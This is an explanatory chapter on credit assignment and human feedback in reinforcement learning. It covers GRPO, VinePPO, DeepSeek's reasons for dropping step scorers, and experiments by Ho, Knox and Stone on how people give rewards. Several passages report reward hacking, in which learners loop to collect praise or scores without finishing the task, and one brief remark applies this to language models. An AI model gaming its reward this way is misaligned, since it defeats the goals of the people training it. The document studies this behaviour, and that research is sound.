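The simplest way to divide a return is evenly. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) mentions a method, IRCR, that gives every step in a run an equal share. The algorithm behind R1-Zero, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is about as simple. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The advantage of each answer is

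A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
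| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Every token in an answer receives the same score. If the model makes a mistake but later fixes it and answers correctly, the mistake still gets +1.73. A wrong answer with nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth gets −0.58 on all ten.

Crediting every step of a correct answer works for the same reason as REINFORCE, which credits every action in a successful run. Sound steps turn up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many answers. The training signal is noisy, but DeepSeek could tolerate a lot of noise. With 16 answers per question and rewards only for correctness and format, its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

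Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls the uniform figure a crude approximation that works for shorter sequences. It is less informative when a model acts as an agent, such as when it browses the web or repairs software over dozens of turns. In one reported setup for software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a mistake in turn 3 and does everything else well, the good turns get the same penalty as the bad one.

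### VinePPO: restarting from the middle

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) scores individual steps without a judge. A language model's state is just the text so far, so a program can return to any point in an answer and have the model finish it again. VinePPO samples nine new continuations from each point between steps and uses the share that succeed as the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

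If 2 of 9 continuations from before a step succeed and 8 of 9 from after it succeed, every token in that step gets 6/9, or +0.67. If 8 of 9 also succeed after the next step, that step gets zero, although GRPO would have rewarded both steps equally. In practice, most steps in the models' solutions to mathematics problems barely changed the chance of success.

Standard PPO also scores individual steps, using a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that for most of training this network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the network with sampled continuations. It was more accurate than both PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each round of training took up to five times as long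 as with PPO on the smaller model and up to twice as long on the larger. But VinePPO needed so many fewer rounds that it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger.

These results are evidence against the idea that credit assignment hardly matters for language models, but they support the claim that a person needn't do it. Both models were small by current standards, though. With nine continuations, the method's estimate for a point with even odds of success is also typically off by about 0.17, which hides small differences between steps. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database can't simply return to an earlier step, because, as Zhang notes, feeding the earlier text to the model again doesn't restore the outside world.

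### DeepSeek's case against scoring steps

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of an answer, early in the development of R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in the original report. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to score well without reasoning well, and the developers then have to retrain the scorer.

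Reward hacking was also DeepSeek's reason for not using learned scores for final answers in this training. In a later revision of the report, DeepSeek keeps both positions and explains why a partial answer is hard to value. A model that reasons at length often revises its earlier work, so an early mistake may not affect the final answer if the model catches it later. A person marking each step for correctness would still penalise that mistake. VinePPO largely avoids this problem because its continuations include any corrections the model makes later.

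The objection about reward hacking applies to learned scorers, so it doesn't rule out checking steps with fixed rules where such rules exist. DeepSeek also used learned scorers, in the form of models of human preference, to train R1 on general questions. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking.

DeepSeek limits its claim to tasks with a reliable automatic check. It left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it describes going further as an open problem.

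### When success is too rare

All these methods need some successes to learn from. Before the first one, an eligibility trace has no reward to pass back, RUDDER's network has no differences in return to explain, and there is no data for estimating the hindsight probabilities. When every answer in a group is wrong, each gets an advantage of zero. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from the others about how to solve it. VinePPO doesn't help either, because the continuations almost always fail too.

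R1-Zero avoided this because it started from a model that could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek credits that model's earlier training on ordinary web pages and books, which included a lot of mathematics and code and so taught it to produce plausible solutions. So people had already shown the model what good reasoning looks like, even though nobody judged its steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues likewise suggest using recordings of human experts when the agent's own exploration isn't enough.

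An agent that starts from nothing has no such help. Suppose any move to the left in the row sends it back to cell 1. It could then need millions of random moves to find a goal 20 cells away, while a person could teach it the route with 20 judgements.

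## What people mean when they give feedback

Twenty judgements are enough only if the algorithm interprets them the way the person meant them. Competing interpretations of human feedback predict different teaching behaviour, so researchers can test them by watching people teach. Teachers who expect a learner to add up their feedback should avoid letting the learner earn praise by going in circles. Teachers judging an action's long-run value should ignore how the learner usually behaves, while those judging its current policy should take that into account.

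### Teaching a dog to stay on the path

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction about circles with virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dogs must follow a path from the bottom-left tile up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner, staying out of the garden that covers the other four tiles.

The researchers recruited 39 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible step on the grid, and used a slider to respond to each step. The slider ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) in between.

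Suppose a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. A learner that takes praise to mean "that was the right thing to do" will learn the route to the house. A learner that tries to maximize its total feedback can do better by walking this loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left onto the starting tile. Four of these six steps earn praise, including the last, which takes the dog off the flowers, and two earn a scolding. Each lap is worth 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, so the dog has a reason to keep circling and never enter the house.

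The participants' real feedback made this lap worth +1.20 on average, and more than zero for 36 of the 39. They didn't seem to think the scoldings would discourage the dog. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, 35 said it would.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiment, sorts participants by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen others rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog that adds up this feedback can collect rewards by walking back and forth along the path instead of going to the house. But a myopic learner, which considers only immediate feedback, would struggle too, because steps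 toward and away from the house receive similar praise. The second group's feedback is therefore evidence against summing, but not good evidence for value shaping. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the full route, or assumed that the dog would learn about path tiles in general.

The researchers tested whether the wording of the scale led people to treat it as a form of conversation, since praise and scolding are things people say. Of 80 new participants, half had a scale of purely physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half had only scolding and praise of different strengths. The wording made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second produced at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would exploit.

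### Training one dog for several days

Rating isolated steps by 24 different dogs is an unusual way to teach, so in a second experiment 37 people each trained a single dog over eight "game days". The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it received, to follow the route perfectly on days six and seven, and to walk the six-step lap on day eight. The teachers' feedback for the lap still totaled +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

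The researchers repeated the experiment with 41 people and seven perfect days in a row. By the end, the lap was worth +0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. Teachers still gave about +0.43, nearly a full "good dog", for each correct step before the last one, even though the dog no longer needed the help.

Ho and colleagues count this as further evidence that people use feedback to communicate, since a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, because after enough practice the average teacher's feedback on this loop was close to what a reward-maximising learner could safely use. The researchers tested only one loop on the final day, so shorter ones may still have had a positive total.

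A simpler explanation for the loops is that a teacher might intend praise as an incentive and not notice that the incentives together reward going in a loop. Even an engineer can make this mistake, as the circling bicycle showed. The dog's behaviour in these experiments never depended on the feedback, so nobody saw a dog exploit the loop.

In the third set of experiments, participants taught learners that responded to their feedback, so a teacher who saw a learner going in circles to collect praise could reduce the rewards. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred which actions the teacher considered correct. In one version, the learner appeared as a preschool child instead of a dog. Ho and colleagues conclude that across all three sets of experiments, people had a strong bias toward using feedback as communication.

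In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) question the common assumption that people learn from social reward and punishment through the same mechanisms as from good and bad outcomes in the environment. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues report that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. Both results concern what people expect of other people and animals, so they may not apply to a teacher who knows that the learner is a program that maximises a score.

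The path experiments are evidence against adding up human feedback, but they don't show which of the other two readings is right. A teacher who praises correct steps could be reporting their value or approving of them as an improvement. The participants did have the information they needed to judge the dog's policy, since their daily estimates of its ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its programmed ability.

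### Judging the same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether that knowledge affects ratings. Teachers often give less feedback as a learner improves, perhaps because they are judging its current policy, or perhaps because they are tired. Tiredness can't explain why someone would praise a step from one learner and punish the same step from another, so the researchers looked for that difference.

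Participants from Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved this way for two runs. On the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

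| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Expected sign if people compare the step with the dog's usual behaviour | Expected sign if people compare the step with the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero | Negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative | Negative |

The first row is hard to explain if a rating measures only the action's optimal value. People tended to approve of the detour when the dog had previously trampled over the green tiles, and to disapprove of it otherwise. The approving group's mean rating was only just significantly positive, but it differed much more clearly from the mean of each other group. This supports interpreting feedback as a judgement of the current policy.

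The second row doesn't fit that reading well. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero, yet participants gave it the lowest mean rating. The ratings in the alright and good groups are what we would expect if people compared the step with the best route. People may judge a competent learner against the best route and a struggling one against a lower standard. They may also want to encourage a learner that has been doing badly, which would produce the same positive ratings without any careful comparison.

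The longer path experiment also gave mixed results. Praise for correct steps fell steadily as the dog improved, as one would expect if people judge the current policy, but it fell less than the advantage predicts. A dog that always takes the correct step has an advantage of zero for that step, yet people were still giving it +0.43 after seven perfect days.

### What silence means

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as a discrete message whose meaning depends partly on the trainer's strategy. They point out that some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal. A learner that knows a trainer's strategy can therefore learn from steps where the trainer gives no feedback.

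For example, suppose one teacher praises 80% of correct actions and never criticises, while another criticises 80% of wrong actions and never praises. The learner takes an action that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher stays silent. The first teacher is silent after 20% of correct actions and all wrong ones, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, that the action was wrong. If the second teacher is silent, the action is 83% likely to have been right.

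Standard learners don't infer what a teacher means by silence; they either ignore it or count it as zero. This matters little when each state has only two actions, because a few explicit judgements soon show which is better. It matters more when there are fifty actions and the teacher only ever praises. Each silence is then evidence against the action just taken, and a learner that ignores it may try the same bad action again.

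Learning a teacher's habits takes time, and the habits can change. Cobot's users stopped giving feedback once they were satisfied, so someone who at first praised good behaviour later responded to it with silence. A learner that still expected praise would then treat the silence as evidence against the behaviour the person liked. Silence is easiest to interpret as a judgement of the current policy, in which case it can mean "carry on as you are", but it can also mean other things.

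### Praise for something that hasn't happened yet

Value shaping, reward shaping and COACH all apply feedback to actions the agent has already taken. But most of the teachers in the kitchen study by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal sometimes used praise to request an action, for example by rewarding an empty bowl.

Suppose the agent in the row of six cells has just moved left from cell 4 to cell 3, and the person gives +1 to encourage it to turn around. TAMER raises its prediction for that move, Q-learning adds the +1 to the move's reward, and COACH makes the move more probable. All three learn the opposite of what the person meant, and correcting for the person's reaction time does not change this.

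This finding doesn't favour any of the three readings. It suggests giving people a separate way to make requests, as the redesigned kitchen agent did. Najar and Chetouani credit Thomaz's work with popularising the term "guidance" for such input. In its narrowest sense, guidance means suggesting a few of the possible actions. It is hard to know how common the habit of making requests through feedback is elsewhere. Teachers in the kitchen could click on the object they were thinking of, which made their requests visible and may have encouraged them to make more. In a study where people can only press a plus or minus key, praise meant for the next action looks the same as mistaken praise for the last one.

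### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

It is also unclear how much behaviour a single rating covers. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that it may refer to one state or a whole sequence of states. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by showing someone two recorded segments of behaviour and asking which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to systems that inferred a person's objective from choices like these.

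To learn from such choices, a system needs a theory of what people compare. The usual one is that people compare summed rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums for the two segments, then

P(person prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The probability is 0.5 when the two sums are equal and approaches 1 as the first increasingly exceeds the second. The system looks for the reward function that makes the person's choices most probable.

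Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think people pay attention to something else. In their alternative, people compare regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards + V(last state)]

where V is the optimal state value. The formula subtracts what the agent collected, plus what it can still collect from where it ended up, from what it could have collected at the start.

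If every move in the row of six cells gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches cell 6, and there is no discounting, the optimal value of a cell is minus its distance from cell 6.

| Segment | Sum of rewards | Value of first cell | Value of last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 → 4 → 5 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 → 3 → 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so someone comparing these sums would have no preference. If the regrets go into the same formula instead, with smaller regret counting as better, it gives a 98% probability that the person prefers the segment heading for the goal, which almost anyone who knew the task would choose.

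When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps, which is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. Buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision under this definition if the ticket was a bad bet. Two actions in the same state differ in regret by as much as they differ in optimal action value. The regret model therefore extends the value-shaping reading to longer stretches of behaviour.

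### The delivery van experiment

To test the two theories on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and cells could also contain coins or roadblocks. Participants from Mechanical Turk first learned the rules by driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

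They scored each theory by its average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the participants' answers. Random guessing scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to average probabilities of 50% for guessing, about 54% for summed reward and about 57% for regret. Regret therefore described people's choices better than summed reward did, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

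A second test used pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, which shows more directly that they were thinking about what would happen after the segment ended.

When the researchers split the choices into small sets for a van to learn from, the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With larger sets, both did well. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences purely to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, that model did worse than driving at random.

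These results favour treating people's choices as judgements of long-run value rather than comparisons of reward. They don't show whether people judge the current policy, since the participants saw short recordings and couldn't follow a learner's progress. The participants had also practised the task. Someone who can't tell a good move from a bad one can't compare regrets, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model will fit less well where people have less expertise.

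### What comparisons can't reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that choices based on summed reward can leave out information the learner needs, however many choices it sees. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always picks the segment with the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the learner can't tell from these choices whether to gamble. A person who compares regrets would prefer the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even in a segment where the gamble lost.

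Preferences based on summed reward may also fail to identify the best behaviour in tasks that can end at different times. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the preference between them stays the same, but the best behaviour can change. For example, an agent should hurry to the goal if each move gives a reward of −1, but should never reach it if each move gives +1. Preferences based on summed reward would be the same in both cases, whereas preferences based on regret would differ because the best behaviour differs.

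### When a system mistakes an advantage for a reward

Most designers of RLHF systems assume that people compare summed rewards, and many of these systems work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains how they could work well even if people compare regrets instead. Training fits a score to each step so that the totals match people's choices. If those choices depend on regret, the fitted scores are the optimal advantages, and the designer then gives them to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

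Treating exact advantages as rewards does no harm, because correct actions throughout add up to zero and any wrong action makes the total negative, as with shaping by the optimal state value. Knox and colleagues prove that the same holds for any scores whose maximum is zero in every state, whatever the discount factor.

Learned scores are rarely exact, and comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to all of them. In the row where each move has a reward of −1, the advantage of going right is 0, and from cells 2 to 5 the advantage of going left is −2. If the learned scores are all 0.5 too high, stepping left and back again adds −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the agent still does best by finishing. If they are all 1.5 too high, the same two steps add −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, and an agent that adds up scores without discounting will never finish. A myopic learner goes right in both cases because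 right still has the higher immediate score.

If the best loop has a positive total score, the agent avoids ending the task, which is harmful when the goal is to finish. If the total is negative, the agent always ends the task, which is harmful when it should continue indefinitely, as in balancing a pole. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned scores in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. In 1,005 runs, treating the scores as rewards worked exactly as well as taking the action with the highest score. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total score predicted which method did better.

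Knox and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, when the agent stays in a finished state and receives no reward. Some segments then contain more active steps than others, so a constant added to the reward for each active step no longer cancels out in comparisons between segments. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Subtracting the highest score in each state would make it exactly zero, but they advise against this because it could change the task if people had been comparing summed rewards.

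A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences in these tests, so they show only that the mistake does little harm if people compare regrets. The evidence that people do this comes mainly from the delivery van experiment. The researchers also warn that, even if people compare regrets, an arbitrary bias for or against ending the task often appears.

Their argument also applies to chatbots such as the original ChatGPT. Developers asked people to compare replies, trained a model to score them, and then adjusted the chatbot to give high-scoring replies. They treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ to zero, although a conversation has many turns. If the scores are rewards, setting γ to zero ignores everything a reply leads to later. If the scores are optimal advantages, the best-scoring reply is also the best for the rest of the conversation, and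 the developers were doing value shaping without calling it that. But the second interpretation requires raters to have considered where each reply would lead, rather than just picking the more pleasing answer.

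## How far ahead a learner should add up human feedback

Researchers combined human feedback with a low discount factor (γ) before chatbot developers did. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, compared the earlier systems that learned from a person's rewards and punishments, and found that all of them discounted the future more steeply than usual. γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function, but Cobot used 0.7, the simulated kitchen robot used 0.75, and TAMER used 0. At γ = 0.75, feedback that comes ten steps later counts for less than 6% as much as immediate feedback. One apparent exception, a controller for a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second later counted for only 13% as much.

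Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers to get these figures, and they report that nobody had pointed out the pattern before. They suspected a common cause, that people praise more than they criticise.

### A surplus of praise

In the kitchen study, 16 of the 18 teachers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training. Knox and Stone then checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in mountain car. Praise added up to more than criticism for 45 of them and equalled it for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game praised more than they criticised, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

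When a trainer gives more praise than criticism, a learner that adds up future feedback can collect more praise by making the task last longer. The imbalance does little harm to a myopic learner, which considers only immediate feedback.

Suppose the agent in the row of six cells learns from human feedback alone, with no task reward. The teacher gives +1 for every move to the right and −0.5 for every move to the left. An agent in cell 5 can finish and collect 1, or it can step back to cell 4, return, and repeat this forever. The second choice has a return of

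−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.4/0.19, or about 2.1, so the agent never finishes. Looping beats finishing whenever γ² + γ > 1.5, which is when γ is above about 0.82. The teacher could prevent this by criticising moves to the left more harshly, but how harshly depends on γ.

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping, starting in cell 5 | Criticism of "left" above which finishing is better |
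|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 0.97 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 |

The teacher could also give more praise for the final move. Three presses of the reward key would be enough at γ = 0.9, but the teacher would need 25 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 no finite number is enough, because the agent can always collect more by going round again.

The back-and-forth between cells 4 and 5 is a positive circuit, like the laps of the bicycle that earned rewards for progress. Potential-based shaping rules such circuits out, but people's feedback rarely has the required form. (Language models that earn a reward for each step of their work can develop a similar habit of repeating steps that score well.)

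### Nineteen models of mountain car trainers

To test whether real feedback contains positive circuits, Knox and Stone reused models of the 19 trainers in the 2009 mountain car study, taking each model from the trainer's third agent. They froze the models and used the predicted judgements as the only reward for a new learner, a version of Sarsa(λ) that also searched up to three steps ahead. The learner practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, and they stopped any episode that reached 400 steps.

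At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, meaning the car did not reach the top of the hill before the episodes ended. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. The cars at γ = 1 often drove well early in training and then quickly got worse. Knox and Stone watched the cars for five of the models, and each car kept repeating roughly the same series of positions and speeds.

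The cars did learn. With each of the 19 models, the car collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but the best way to collect it was to stay off the hilltop.

Knox and Stone raise an important caveat themselves. The trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, which respond only to immediate feedback, so they had no reason to make their praise meaningful when summed over time. They also never saw a car drive in circles to collect praise. A person who saw this might stop praising the car, but a frozen model of human feedback keeps predicting the same approval.

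### Training far-sighted agents directly

The second experiment therefore had people train agents that were adding up feedback from the start. It used an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. The first part of this algorithm is TAMER's model of the trainer, Ĥ. The second is value iteration, a standard planning method that uses knowledge of where each action leads to recalculate the value of every state:

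V(s) ← the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that setting γ to 0 gives the original TAMER.

VI-TAMER recalculated the value of every state about once every 20 milliseconds, or 40 times between moves. Suppose a teacher in the row of six cells has so far approved only the last step, from cell 5 to cell 6. Q-learning takes five runs to carry that approval back to cell 1, while value iteration takes at most five sweeps, or a tenth of a second. A VI-TAMER agent's behaviour is therefore almost always close to the best for the feedback it has received, so if the agent avoids the goal, the likely cause is the sum it is maximising.

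Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells. The start and the water were next to each other with a wall between them, and the shortest route around it took 19 moves. The workers first steered the robot to the water themselves and practised giving feedback. The real session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves, and lasted four minutes at most. After excluding unusable sessions, Knox and Stone had 42 trainers, seven to ten at each of five discount factors.

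Success fell steadily as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than agents with γ = 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The experiment therefore supports a short horizon but does not show that zero is best.

The trainers did adapt, as predicted. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than criticism, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more criticism. One trainer at 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

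But few trainers adapted enough. When Knox and Stone examined the models after training, 35 of the 42 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly criticised. The trainers of the other seven had all given at least 1.6 times as much criticism as praise. Within each group, every agent that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any agent that did. It would be hard to explain without positive circuits why the agents that received the most praise relative to criticism were the least successful.

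Four minutes gives people little time to discover that their praise is doing harm, and they might learn to avoid the problem with more practice. But they would then be adapting their teaching to the algorithm, and Knox and Stone would prefer that designers choose a discount factor that suits the feedback people naturally give.

### Sending the agent back to the start

An agent that values future praise has a reason to avoid the goal only because the praise stops there. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) removed that reason by changing the task from episodic (it ends) to continuing (it goes on indefinitely). When the agent reached the water, the program moved it back to the start, and the learner treated feedback from the next run as a consequence of finishing the last one.

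With the same feedback as before, an agent in the row of six cells now earns +1 on every move, forever, if it always goes right. At γ = 0.9 its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 2.1 for stepping back and forth between cells 5 and 4, so finishing is now the better choice.

Suppose a teacher scores every move too high by a constant c. In a continuing task, every policy collects this extra c on every step, so every return rises by c/(1 − γ) and the best policy stays the same.

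This argument applies only when praise is too generous by the same amount everywhere. In the earlier example, the person gives a single +1 for going right from cell 3. The agent receives it once every five moves if it makes full laps of the row, but once every two if it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4. At γ = 0.9, the lap is worth 2.4 and the loop 5.3, so the agent still loops.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change and 107 new trainers. Agents with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now succeeded about equally often, with the highest rate at 0.99. Only agents with γ = 1 did worse, and even compared with 0.99 the difference was only borderline significant. A γ of 1 also suits continuing tasks badly, because the sum of future rewards can grow without limit. When γ was 0.9 or below, agents that received more praise were now more successful, as one would normally expect.

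Comparisons within each experiment give better evidence that continuing the task removes most of the penalty for looking ahead. Comparing the two experiments directly is less reliable because the second group of trainers may have been less skilled. At γ = 0 a learner ignores everything after the current action, so it makes no difference whether the task continues, yet the second group had a lower success rate at γ = 0 than the first. This difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

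### What the far-sighted agents had learned

If all values of γ below 1 work equally well, a designer might as well choose 0, which turns the problem into supervised learning. With a higher value, the agent might learn the trainer's goal in addition to which moves the trainer likes. Knox and Stone tested this on the agents that had reached the water five times during training.

Each agent was first placed in ten cells away from the best route. Agents with higher discount factors found the water from these cells more often, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 found it from all ten. These agents may also have wandered through more of the maze during training. If so, some of their trainers would already have judged moves in those cells.

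The second test resembles the new door in the row of cells. The researchers put an obstacle on the best route, two cells from the water, and gave each agent 100 moves to find another way. They set the predicted feedback for the two moves into the blocked cell to zero because no trainer had judged those moves with the obstacle in place.

| Discount factor during training | Agents that still reached the water |
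|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A myopic agent has no stored goal from which to work out a detour, so the theory predicts its failure here. Nine agents with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded, which shows that live human feedback can convey more than a list of approved moves. But ten agents with the same discount factor failed, even though they had learned the original route.

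The difference may lie in what their trainers praised. As Knox and Stone point out in their 2014 article, a trainer who gives +1 for every move along the intended route and −1 for every other move conveys only the route, whatever the discount factor. In the row of six cells, an agent trained this way would not use a door from cell 1 to cell 6, because the trainer has marked going left from cell 1 as wrong. A trainer who gives +1 only at the goal conveys the goal. A high discount factor lets an agent learn a goal only if the feedback conveys it, and many of the participants described using something like the first strategy.

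### When the learner updates only nearby states

VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state between moves, which is easy with 30 cells and impossible in most realistic tasks. Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) and many other common algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent. To study the effect of this local bias, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, a variant that simulates possible 40-step paths from the agent's current cell and updates only the values along them.

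In a continuing task with γ at 0.99, VI-TAMER agents needed 93 moves on average to reach the water for the first time. Agents with local updates needed 272, and significantly fewer of them reached it ten times before training ended. The local-update agents also made fewer updates in total, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference, since four times as many updates would have extended their exhaustive search by less than one step.

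They again blame the surplus of praise. All values start at zero, and praise raises the values of the cells near the agent. Distant cells often receive no updates and stay at zero, so the agent goes back to the familiar cells, which have higher values. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water, because the agent never gets there.

Continuing the task no longer gave a clear advantage overall, though it may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the agents that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone also reran the mountain car experiment as a continuing task, using the same frozen models and a learner with local bias. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor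 from 0.3 upward. Its performance still peaked at 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

Another study added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. In episodic tasks with only one ending, a teacher can make the agent hurry to finish by criticising everything it does, but this fails when the agent can end the episode sooner in the pit. For example, if the row had a trapdoor beside cell 1 and the teacher gave −1 for every move, an agent that didn't discount would jump through the trapdoor for a total of −1 rather than walk to cell 6 for a total of −5.

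VI-TAMER again did best in the continuing version. But in the episodic version, the agents with local updates reached the water ten times more often than the VI-TAMER agents. Knox and Stone think these weaker planners were less likely to discover the positive circuits. So a designer who sees a simple learner do well with summed human feedback can't assume that a more capable learner will do at least as well.

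One way to counter local bias is to start with high estimates everywhere, so that the agent keeps trying new places until experience lowers the estimates. Knox and Stone warn that very high starting estimates would make the agent explore for a long time regardless of the trainer's feedback, which would frustrate the trainer and lose the speed that makes human feedback attractive.

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, tried a single demonstration instead. A person steers the agent to the goal once, and the program works out a reward function that would explain the route. The model of the trainer starts from this function and then learns from feedback as usual. In the same kind of maze, at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, agents that started with a demonstration needed less feedback to learn the best route.

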